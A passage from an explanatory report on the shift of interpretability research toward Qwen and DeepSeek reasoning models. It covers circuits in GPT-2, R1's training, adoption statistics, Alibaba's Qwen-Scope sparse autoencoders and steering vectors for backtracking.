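# The shift of interpretability research toward Qwen, DeepSeek and open reasoning models

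## From GPT-2 and Pythia to open reasoning models

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network computes its output. A language model learns its rules for continuing a sentence during training, rather than having them written by its developers. These rules are spread over millions or billions of numerical parameters, and researchers have to recover them afterwards. Until about 2024, much of this work used two families of small models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Since January 2025, a growing share has used models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and DeepSeek, because these models write out long chains of reasoning and researchers can study the internal computations that produce them.

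What counts as an explanation is debatable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a practical standard, under which someone understands a network if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. The paper distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart, propose a function for each part and test the proposal. In concept-based work, they start from a human concept, such as "this answer is wrong", and look for where the network represents it.

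Either way, the researcher has to read the numbers inside the model while it runs, and often has to overwrite some of them before the computation continues. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually return only text. Interpretability research outside those companies therefore depends on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their training data may still be secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Pythia is fully open, while GPT-2, Qwen and the DeepSeek models are open-weight only.

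### GPT-2 small and Pythia as standard subjects

All of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step at layer l as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

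where h is the token's vector, a is the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and f is the output of a feed-forward network. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a researcher can ask what any one part contributed. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

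GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It runs on ordinary hardware, and a researcher can test all 144 heads one at a time. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built Pythia for research and released it in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with public training data and 154 checkpoints per model. Researchers also developed tools around these models. The logit lens, which began on GPT-2, converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token scores to show what the model would predict at that point.

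*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known result of this period, shows what researchers could learn from such a small model. It examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people. In one of them, Mary and John visit a store together, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to"; the next word should be "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. To find the attention heads responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on one sentence but replaced the output of a single head, along a chosen path, with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. If this weakened the preference for "Mary", the head contributed to the behaviour. Working backwards from the prediction, they found a circuit (a part of the network responsible for one behaviour) of 26 heads.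 Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads use this signal to turn the attention of the name-mover heads away from "John", and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name. In a separate check, the name-mover heads placed the name they received among the five top-scored tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

That account is very detailed, but it covers a very small behaviour and is still incomplete. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name-mover heads, backup heads took over their function. The circuit also failed the hardest of their tests, and they left the feed-forward networks for later work. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to GPT-2 small and the same sentences, partly because a one-token answer is easy to score and partly because the results can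 be compared with existing literature.

Much of the value of this work depends on what Rai and colleagues call universality, the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different models. If they do, a finding in GPT-2 small is evidence about models thousands of times larger. Otherwise, researchers must study each model separately, and what they find depends on which models they choose.

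### DeepSeek-R1 and the models trained on its reasoning

GPT-2 and Pythia are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or reason at length. Reasoning models have had that further training. Before answering, they write a reasoning trace, in which they may set out a plan, try it, detect an error and start again. Abandoning or rechecking what they have just written is called backtracking, and there is little of it to study in the older models.

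Size alone does not make a model reason at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compares the reasoning model R1 with GPT-4o, which is much larger than any Pythia model but is not a reasoning model, on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7% of the problems, while R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. The paper adds that non-reasoning models rarely reflect on their work or backtrack. Pythia's training sequences were 2,048 tokens long, so R1's average reasoning trace on these problems is more than four times as long.

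OpenAI introduced a reasoning model, o1, in 2024 but kept its parameters private. Alibaba released an open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, the same year. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which was much stronger than QwQ, along with six smaller models and a second version of R1 with an unusually simple training history.

The version with the simple history is R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and applied reinforcement learning directly, with no worked examples of reasoning in between. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded an answer for being correct and for keeping its reasoning between a pair of tags, and ignored what the reasoning said. The algorithm then compared each reward with the rest of its group:

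advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Ignoring the format reward, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, while limiting how much the model can change in one step.

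During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek found that the number of reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold from the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

DeepSeek presents this as behaviour that emerged from the reward alone, but two details in its own account are reasons for some caution. Answers grew longer throughout training, and DeepSeek doubled the length limit at about step 8,200, close to the spike, so some of the rise in word counts may come from longer text. V3-Base's pretraining data also contained a good deal of reasoning-like material, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the reward may have amplified behaviour the base model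 already had.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It next fine-tuned the model on a large set of selected answers and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as o1.

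Few academic groups can run experiments inside a 671-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits per parameter, it occupies about 1.3 terabytes, while a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics card. The six smaller models, here called the R1 distills, are therefore very important for interpretability. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models (Llama is Meta's open-weight family) on 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, and suggested that they would help researchers understand the mechanisms behind long reasoning.

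| R1 distill | Starting model | AIME 2024, accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning traces. DeepSeek drew them from a checkpoint taken after R1's first round of reinforcement learning, kept only those with correct answers, and discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek trained the distills to imitate these samples and did not apply reinforcement learning to them. This worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, which gave 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distill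 of the same size.

Despite the DeepSeek name, four of the six distills are fine-tuned Qwen models. The fine-tuning was small compared with the pretraining. DeepSeek made two or three passes over roughly 4.3 billion tokens, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. When a distill backtracks, the mechanism responsible could come from the reasoning traces it was trained to imitate or from the original Qwen or Llama model.

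### Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen2.5 models in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each as a base model and in a version tuned to follow instructions. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on 18 trillion tokens, with particular weight on knowledge, code and mathematics. Researchers can repeat an experiment at several sizes within the family, as they can with Pythia, but they don't have access to Qwen2.5's training data as they do to Pythia's.

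The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes six dense models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The larger mixture-of-experts model has 235 billion parameters. The training data doubled to about 36 trillion tokens, including some text generated by Qwen2.5 models. One stage of pretraining, about 5 trillion tokens long, raised the share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. Qwen3 base models have therefore been trained on a lot of reasoning data before any dedicated reasoning training, so they are a less clean baseline for studying that training than the term "base model" suggests.

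Qwen3's main novelty for interpretability is that the same parameters can answer in thinking mode, with a reasoning trace, or in non-thinking mode, without one. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes the mechanism. In thinking mode, the model reasons between an opening and a closing tag. To turn thinking off, the software inserts the two tags with nothing between them, and the model has learned to answer directly after an empty block. Alibaba taught the largest models both modes by fine-tuning them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, then distilled both into the smaller ones. Users can also set a thinking budget that caps the length of the trace. Later generations keep the two modes. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a comparison of open models that handle images and video as well as text, lists an official thinking mode for Qwen3.8-27B and for all five Qwen3.5 models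 it includes.

To study the effect of reasoning with the R1 distills, researchers compare two sets of parameters, those of the distill and those of its starting model. Qwen3 allows the comparison within one set because the same model has thinking and non-thinking modes. However, the non-thinking mode cannot substitute for a model without reasoning training, since the same post-training produced both modes.

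### Reading and changing activations

The Mary-and-John circuit explains one token, but a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens has no single output to work back from. Most research on reasoning models uses coarser tools. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that use these tools to find reasoning behaviours in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs.

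A direction is a fixed vector in the residual stream that researchers take to stand for one property or behaviour, such as being about to backtrack. The simplest way to find one is the difference in means, which is the average activation where the property is present minus the average where it is absent. In steering, researchers add the direction to the residual stream or subtract it while the model runs, to see how the output changes.

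Suppose that activations have three numbers instead of several thousand, and that they average (3, 1, 0) just before backtracking and (1, 1, 1) elsewhere. The difference in means gives the direction (2, 0, −1). Suppose also that the current activation is (1, 2, 1) and the model chooses between only two next words, "Wait" and "So". The score for "Wait" is the first number minus the third, and the score for "So" is the second number. "Wait" therefore scores 0 and "So" scores 2, which gives "Wait" a probability of about 12%. Adding the direction once changes the activation to (3, 2, 0), so "Wait" scores 3 against 2 and its probability rises to about 73%. Subtracting the direction from the original activation instead lowers the probability to below 1%.

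A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether a model's latest answer is correct. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, so a probe can find a property in the activations that the model does not use. Steering comes closer to a causal test, but strong steering can push the residual stream to values it never has in normal use. Successful steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily produces it that way.

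Probes and differences in means both require the researcher to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, with as little error as it can manage:

activation ≈ constant + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Each dictionary entry d is a direction, and nearly all of the strengths s are zero for any given token. A feature is an entry together with the inputs that activate it. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages where its strength is high, so a label such as "uncertainty" starts as a guess from examples. These passages can look much the same for a feature that responds to hesitation in the reasoning and one that responds only to the word "wait".

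## How far research has moved to Chinese open models, and why

In August 2026, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, reported a count of the models mentioned in about 500,000 AI papers on arXiv. In 2024, about 30% of papers mentioned an American open model and about 10% a Chinese one. By August 2026, 25–30% mentioned an American model and about 40% a Chinese one. A paper can mention both, and the American share fell only slightly, so most of the change comes from new mentions of Chinese models rather than from researchers dropping American ones.

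Lambert has an interest in the result, because a large Chinese lead strengthens the case for funding American models. On the website of his newsletter, Interconnects, he describes the ATOM Project, his coalition for open American models, and discloses that Arcee AI, an American developer of open models, has paid him as an adviser since June 2026. He used to lead post-training for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that supports open AI research. His count therefore needs checking against others. His public dashboard can't provide that check. According to Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*, it tracks downloads and derivative models, not papers.

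### Why the counts disagree

Shares of 30–40% are plausible only if the search covers the full text of each paper. A full-text search counts every paper that mentions a model, whether the researchers experimented on it, compared their own model with it or only cited it. Searching only titles and abstracts gives much smaller shares and a different ranking. Keenable's *Llama remains research’s dominant open model*, an automatically generated analysis of 277,735 AI papers, finds Llama in the titles or abstracts of 1.92% of papers between July 1 and August 24, 2026, and Qwen in 1.30%. Llama's share peaked at 2.66% at the end of 2024, when Qwen's was still small.

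These results don't necessarily contradict Lambert's. Keenable compares two model families, while Lambert adds up all the models from each country, including DeepSeek on the Chinese side. Abstracts also tend to name a model only when it is central to the paper, so a study that tests a general method on Qwen2.5-7B may mention Qwen only when describing its experiments.

The ranking also depends on how the papers are chosen. Keenable's *Qwen overtook Llama in the 2026 research sample* ranks Qwen first, with 20 of the 67 model mentions for 2026 (29.9%), against 17.9% for Llama. However, that sample has only 88 papers across three years, all found through targeted searches, and a few different papers could change the order. The larger count is better evidence, though it too is automated and measures only mentions.

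In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed papers to find out how many needed access to a model's weights. They chose eight open model families and looked at papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of them in the title or abstract. Only 258 of 557 papers needed the weights, counting a paper once for each family it named. The figure was 49 of 100 for GPT-2, 12 of 100 for Falcon (a family from the United Arab Emirates) and 17 of 46 for the first two generations of Qwen. Some of the other papers mentioned the model without using it.

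This study can't show which model family is most popular, because it included at most 100 papers per family and favoured highly cited ones. It also left out Pythia and ended before R1 was released. It does confirm how much interpretability depends on open weights. Miller and colleagues also examined 137 papers on closed models, in which researchers almost exclusively sent prompts and read the replies.

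### Downloads and derivative models

Chinese models lead more clearly in downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total, and Llama for 476 million of the American total. DeepSeek had reached only 128 million by January 2026.

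Any request to the server that holds a model's files counts as a download. Automated software tests can request the same small model thousands of times, while a university that downloads a model once and studies it for a year adds only one to the count. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find the same trend in their other measures of use.

One of those measures is the number of derivatives, which are uploaded models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing model. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when all Chinese models had 70%. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The monthly figures are noisy, and spam produced an outlier in June 2024 even though the count excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security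 Review Commission, puts the total number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at over 100,000.

All of these counts cover AI research or AI use in general. No published count appears to cover interpretability papers alone, and the general figures are a poor substitute. Someone who trains a probe on Qwen3-8B may download the model once and never upload a derivative. The most downloaded models are also not necessarily the ones that interpretability researchers prefer. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen distill ranks fourth in its size class, with 24.7 million downloads by May 2026. The distills with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters are much easier to experiment on, but none of them makes the top ten in its class. Pythia-160m ranks eighth among models under a billion parameters, with 13.4 million downloads.

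There is therefore good evidence that AI research in general has shifted toward Chinese open models, though the size of the shift depends on the measure. For interpretability, the evidence comes from individual studies that use Qwen and DeepSeek models. These studies show that researchers now do important work on the models, but they aren't enough to estimate what share of interpretability research uses them.

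### Why researchers chose Qwen and DeepSeek

Small models probably explain much of the shift. Miller and colleagues note that most of the open models they studied have 7 to 70 billion parameters and can run on one graphics processor or a small cluster, which makes them attractive to researchers with little computing power. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*, and Qwen has 44% of those. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA and three other developers combined.

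Most of DeepSeek's own models are very large, and they account for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters. Interpretability researchers who want to study DeepSeek's style of reasoning therefore often use a distill (a smaller model trained on DeepSeek's outputs), usually one based on Qwen.

Qwen's pairs of base and tuned models also make it easier to study what tuning changes, since researchers can look for the same direction or feature in both. But Alibaba did not release base models for Qwen3-32B or the largest Qwen3 model, as Lambert points out in *Interconnects*.

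Open licences may have been necessary for Qwen's success, but they did little to distinguish it from its competitors. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, both of which let anyone modify and redistribute the models. But GPT-2 and Pythia also came with permissive licences, so licensing can't be why researchers moved away from them. Meta's licence for Llama has more conditions, yet Lambert and Brand count licensing among the reasons for Llama 3's popularity.

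Visible reasoning traces are the obvious reason to use these models for research on reasoning, but they can't explain the wider shift on their own, because it began before R1. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise among derivatives to Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024, four months before R1. Visible traces are also no longer unique to Chinese models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write them too, and by May 2026 these were the most downloaded models in two size classes. But they arrived months after R1, when researchers could already build on published experiments with the R1 distills.

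This head start tends to grow. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to new versions, which lead to more adoption. Something similar happens in research, because once a group has published a backtracking direction for one model, the easiest way for others to test the result is to use the same model. Researchers kept using GPT-2 small for years partly for this reason.

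Ready-made tools can strengthen the shift to Qwen, but they came too late to start it. Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of a model is expensive, and in *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) cite this cost as a reason SAE research outside companies was limited. That year, their team at Google DeepMind released a large set of trained SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Alibaba did not release a comparable set for Qwen, called Qwen-Scope, until April 2026, well after Qwen had become the most downloaded model family.

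### How Alibaba trained Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes 544 SAEs for seven models. They are divided into 14 groups, two per model, and each group contains one SAE for every layer of its model.

| Model | Version | Layers | Features per layer | Features active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | base | 28 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | base | 36 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
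| Qwen3-30B-A3B | base | 48 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | base | 24 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | base | 32 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | instruct | 64 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | base | 40 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 or 100 |

The two models with "A3B" in their names are mixture-of-experts models. For these, the smaller dictionary allows 50 active features and the larger one 100.

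To train the SAEs, Alibaba ran text through each model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. Alibaba Cloud says it used 0.5 billion tokens, sampled from the model's own pretraining data. For each activation, the SAE computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, keeps the largest 50 or 100, depending on the setting, and sets the rest to zero. At the setting of 50, an SAE for Qwen3-8B describes an activation of 4,096 numbers using at most 50 of 65,536 features, or fewer than one in a thousand.

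Some dictionary entries may never activate, so Alibaba added a second training objective that reduces the number of these dead features, and nearly all the released SAEs ended up with very few. Alibaba also excluded activations that are far larger than the rest, which occur especially at the first token of a text, because they would dominate the error that the SAE is trained to reduce.

Six of the seven models are base models, so their SAEs describe the network before any dedicated reasoning training. The exception is Qwen3.5-27B, which *Qwen-Scope* labels only as an "instruct" model. It can probably write reasoning traces, since Qwen3.5 models generally have a thinking mode. But Alibaba trained its SAEs, like the others, on pretraining data rather than on the model's own traces. They may therefore lack features for patterns that appear mainly in long reasoning, although Qwen's pretraining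 data does include some reasoning text. Researchers who want SAEs trained on a dedicated reasoning model have to use others, such as those that the interpretability company Goodfire trained on R1.

### What Alibaba did with the features

*Qwen-Scope* presents four uses: steering, evaluation, work on data, and further training. The evidence for steering is the thinnest, with only two examples, which show that it can work but not how often it fails. In one, a Qwen3 model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. Alibaba ranked the features by their strength in the faulty response, found one for Chinese text near the top and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. In the other, strengthening a feature for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style.

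The evaluation work uses features to estimate how much the questions in a benchmark repeat one another. For each question, Alibaba recorded which features were active at the last token. It then calculated

redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

where N is the number of questions, F is the number of different features that the whole benchmark activates, and cₙ is the average share of those features that n randomly chosen questions activate.

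Suppose a benchmark has two questions, one activating features 1, 2 and 3 and the other features 2, 3 and 4. Either question alone covers three of the four features, and both together cover all of them, so the redundancy is (0.75 + 1) / 4, or about 0.44. If the questions each activated three features but shared none, either alone would cover half of the six features, and the redundancy would be (0.5 + 1) / 6, or 0.25.

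Alibaba compared this score with a more compute-intensive measure, based on how well small subsets of a benchmark reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.85. Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, so benchmark size may account for some of the agreement. It can't account for all of it, because GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, scores as more redundant than a general-knowledge benchmark with 3,000 questions.

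The same method showed that MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of the features that MATH activates. Alibaba suggests that developers who use MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss. Features at a single token may not support that conclusion, since a model could activate the same features for two problems and solve only one of them.

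Alibaba built a toxicity detector without training a new classifier. It took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts in each of 13 languages and selected the features that activated much more often on the toxic ones. The detector flags a text if any selected feature activates on any token. On English texts, it scored above 0.90 on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. With a tenth of the examples, it kept about 99% of its performance. Features selected using English texts also worked fairly well in Russian and French but worse in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic, so they don't represent toxicity independently of language.

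Alibaba also used features to decide which safety examples to write. It looked for safety-related features that existing training examples did not activate, generated prompts meant to activate each one, and kept only those that did. It then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions and different sets of safety examples, and measured how often the model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones.

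| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 40,000 real | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 ordinary synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 feature-based | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

Alibaba Cloud advertises a roughly fifteenfold gain in data efficiency, which appears to come from comparing 8,000 examples with 120,000. This is generous, because accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of real examples, and 40,000 gave a worse result than 8,000. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often with the feature-based examples than with 8,000 real ones. The whole gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which is useful but not the improvement readers would expect from "safety data".

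The last experiments used features during training. A model's Chinese-language feature grows stronger over the tokens before it unexpectedly switches into Chinese. Alibaba therefore added a penalty during fine-tuning whenever that feature rose above its normal level in non-Chinese text. With the larger of two training sets, the share of responses that slipped into Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.96% to 0.66% for Qwen3-8B. Another penalty-based method reached 0.70% on the larger model, so SAE features gave only a small advantage there. Alibaba also tested the method on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, which makes the result less likely to be specific to Qwen.

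The reinforcement-learning experiment is more relevant to reasoning, partly because the first attempt failed. Alibaba tried to steer models towards better answers and train on those answers, but steering could not solve problems that needed precise multi-step reasoning, and it could make the text less fluent.

Alibaba then steered models towards a fault, endless repetition, in order to train them out of it. It found features that grew stronger as a model became stuck repeating itself. Suppressing them reduced the repetition, and strengthening them caused it in otherwise normal responses, which is good evidence that they help to produce it. Endless repetition is usually too rare during reinforcement learning for a model to learn much from it, so Alibaba added one deliberately repetitive answer to each group of normal answers. The algorithm compares the answers within a group, as in R1-Zero's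 training, so the model could learn to avoid the repetitive one. In three Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Anyone who had looked only at the faulty responses might have labelled the repetition features "endless repetition", which would have been too narrow. The features were also active when the model repeated a question at the user's request and when it copied out the options of a multiple-choice question, so suppressing them throughout training could have damaged useful behaviour.

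### Other public SAE suites

Qwen-Scope covers newer models than competing suites, but fewer parts of each model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces another set of SAEs for Qwen3, compares five public suites.

| Suite | Models | Parts of the model | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | residual stream, attention, feed-forward networks, transcoders | SlimPajama (public) |
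| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | residual stream, attention, feed-forward networks, transcoders | proprietary |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | residual stream, attention, feed-forward networks, transcoders | proprietary |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | residual stream | proprietary |
| *Discovering Millions* | Qwen3 instruct models | residual stream, attention, feed-forward networks | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

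The Gemma and Llama suites include transcoders, while neither Qwen suite does, which limits the questions a researcher can study with the Qwen suites. SAEs on the residual stream show which features are present after a layer, but not whether the attention heads or the feed-forward network put them there. A transcoder helps with the feed-forward network's part. It is a sparse network that predicts the feed-forward network's output from its input, so a researcher can follow how earlier features produce later ones. Gemma may therefore still be the better choice for tracing a circuit like the one in GPT-2 small.

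Qwen-Scope has better coverage of layers and model types than the original Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models but only selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Qwen-Scope covers all 64 layers of a Qwen model that size and includes two mixture-of-experts models. Researchers can also browse Qwen-Scope features on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page without downloading anything, although the site has not enabled searches that run a user's own text through the model.

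The suite in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* is in some ways better suited to reasoning research than Alibaba's. It covers the tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, which can answer in thinking mode, and its training text is public. But that text consists of educational web pages, so its dictionaries, like Alibaba's, come from ordinary documents rather than from the models' reasoning traces.

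## Backtracking directions and their origin in base models

Three early studies of backtracking, all from 2025 and with several authors in common, relied mainly on steering rather than large SAE dictionaries. Their combined conclusion was that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. That conclusion has since lost some support because the third study's results changed considerably in a 2026 revision.

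### Directions for reasoning behaviours

For *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) read 100 reasoning traces from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o to decide which behaviours to look for. They settled on six: restating the task, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. Backtracking here means dropping the current approach for another, so just rechecking a calculation may not count.

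Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks for the study in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The R1 distills answered them, and GPT-4o divided each trace into passages and gave each one of the six labels. In one example, R1 tries to solve a riddle about what has cities but no houses. GPT-4o labelled the sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" as backtracking, and "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty. Labelling involves judgement, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or marked one that wasn't there.

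Venhoff and colleagues also used the labels to compare the distills with ordinary models. On 100 of the tasks, five distills averaged 27.6 sentences per response, against 14.4 for five Qwen and Llama models not trained on R1's traces. The distills spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. Both groups spent similar shares on restating the task and on deduction, so the researchers left those two behaviours out of the steering experiments.

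For each remaining behaviour, they computed a difference in means at every layer:

u = (mean activation in passages with the behaviour) − (mean activation over all traces)

Each labelled passage contributed up to ten of its own tokens, plus the token just before it, where the model predicts the start of the new behaviour. Subtracting the overall average, instead of the average over text without the behaviour, makes little difference to the direction when the behaviour is rare. It mainly shortens the vector, and Venhoff and colleagues rescaled all the vectors to the length of the average activation anyway. Adding a vector of that length changes the residual stream substantially.

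They still had to choose a layer. Adding each candidate vector at each layer and rerunning the model would have been slow, so they estimated the effect with attribution patching:

estimated effect ≈ u · g

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the measured change in the model's next-token predictions grows as each number in the activation changes. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the size of this effect over all 500 traces and chose the layer with the highest average. For backtracking, this was layer 12 of 32 in the Llama-8B distill, layer 17 of 28 in Qwen-1.5B and layer 29 of 48 in Qwen-14B. The first few layers of the Llama distill also had high averages, but they were excluded because vectors there closely resembled the model's representations of individual tokens. Qwen-14B did not show this pattern.

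They then steered the distills on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector increased the share of tokens in backtracking passages, and subtracting it reduced that share, sometimes to nearly zero. The vectors for uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way, in both Qwen and Llama distills. The backtracking and uncertainty vectors pointed in moderately similar directions, which makes sense if models often express doubt just before they change approach. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines whether low confidence causes the change.

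These results show that a single vector can control how often a distill backtracks. Responses stopped at 1,000 tokens, so the results cover only the early part of long traces. They also don't show whether the extra backtracking helps. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does, finding that the behaviours that become more common in reasoning models are not the ones that best predict correct answers. Successful recovery does help on some tasks. Where step-by-step computation matters, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as models tuned only to follow instructions. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark that the paper describes as pattern matching, the instruction-tuned models recovered more often.

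*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured accuracy directly. It computed a vector for error-checking from school mathematics problems with deliberately inserted errors, then added it to four reasoning models on standard benchmarks. Adding the vector raised accuracy modestly in all four, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. One explanation the paper offers for the small gains is that it added the vector at every step, which can make a model revise work that was already correct. The effect therefore probably depends on when in a trace the vector is added.

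### A backtracking direction in base Llama

A distill begins as a copy of its base model, so its backtracking direction may have existed before DeepSeek fine-tuned it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distill answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the distill backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models over the text the distill had written and computed a separate difference in means from each model's activations.

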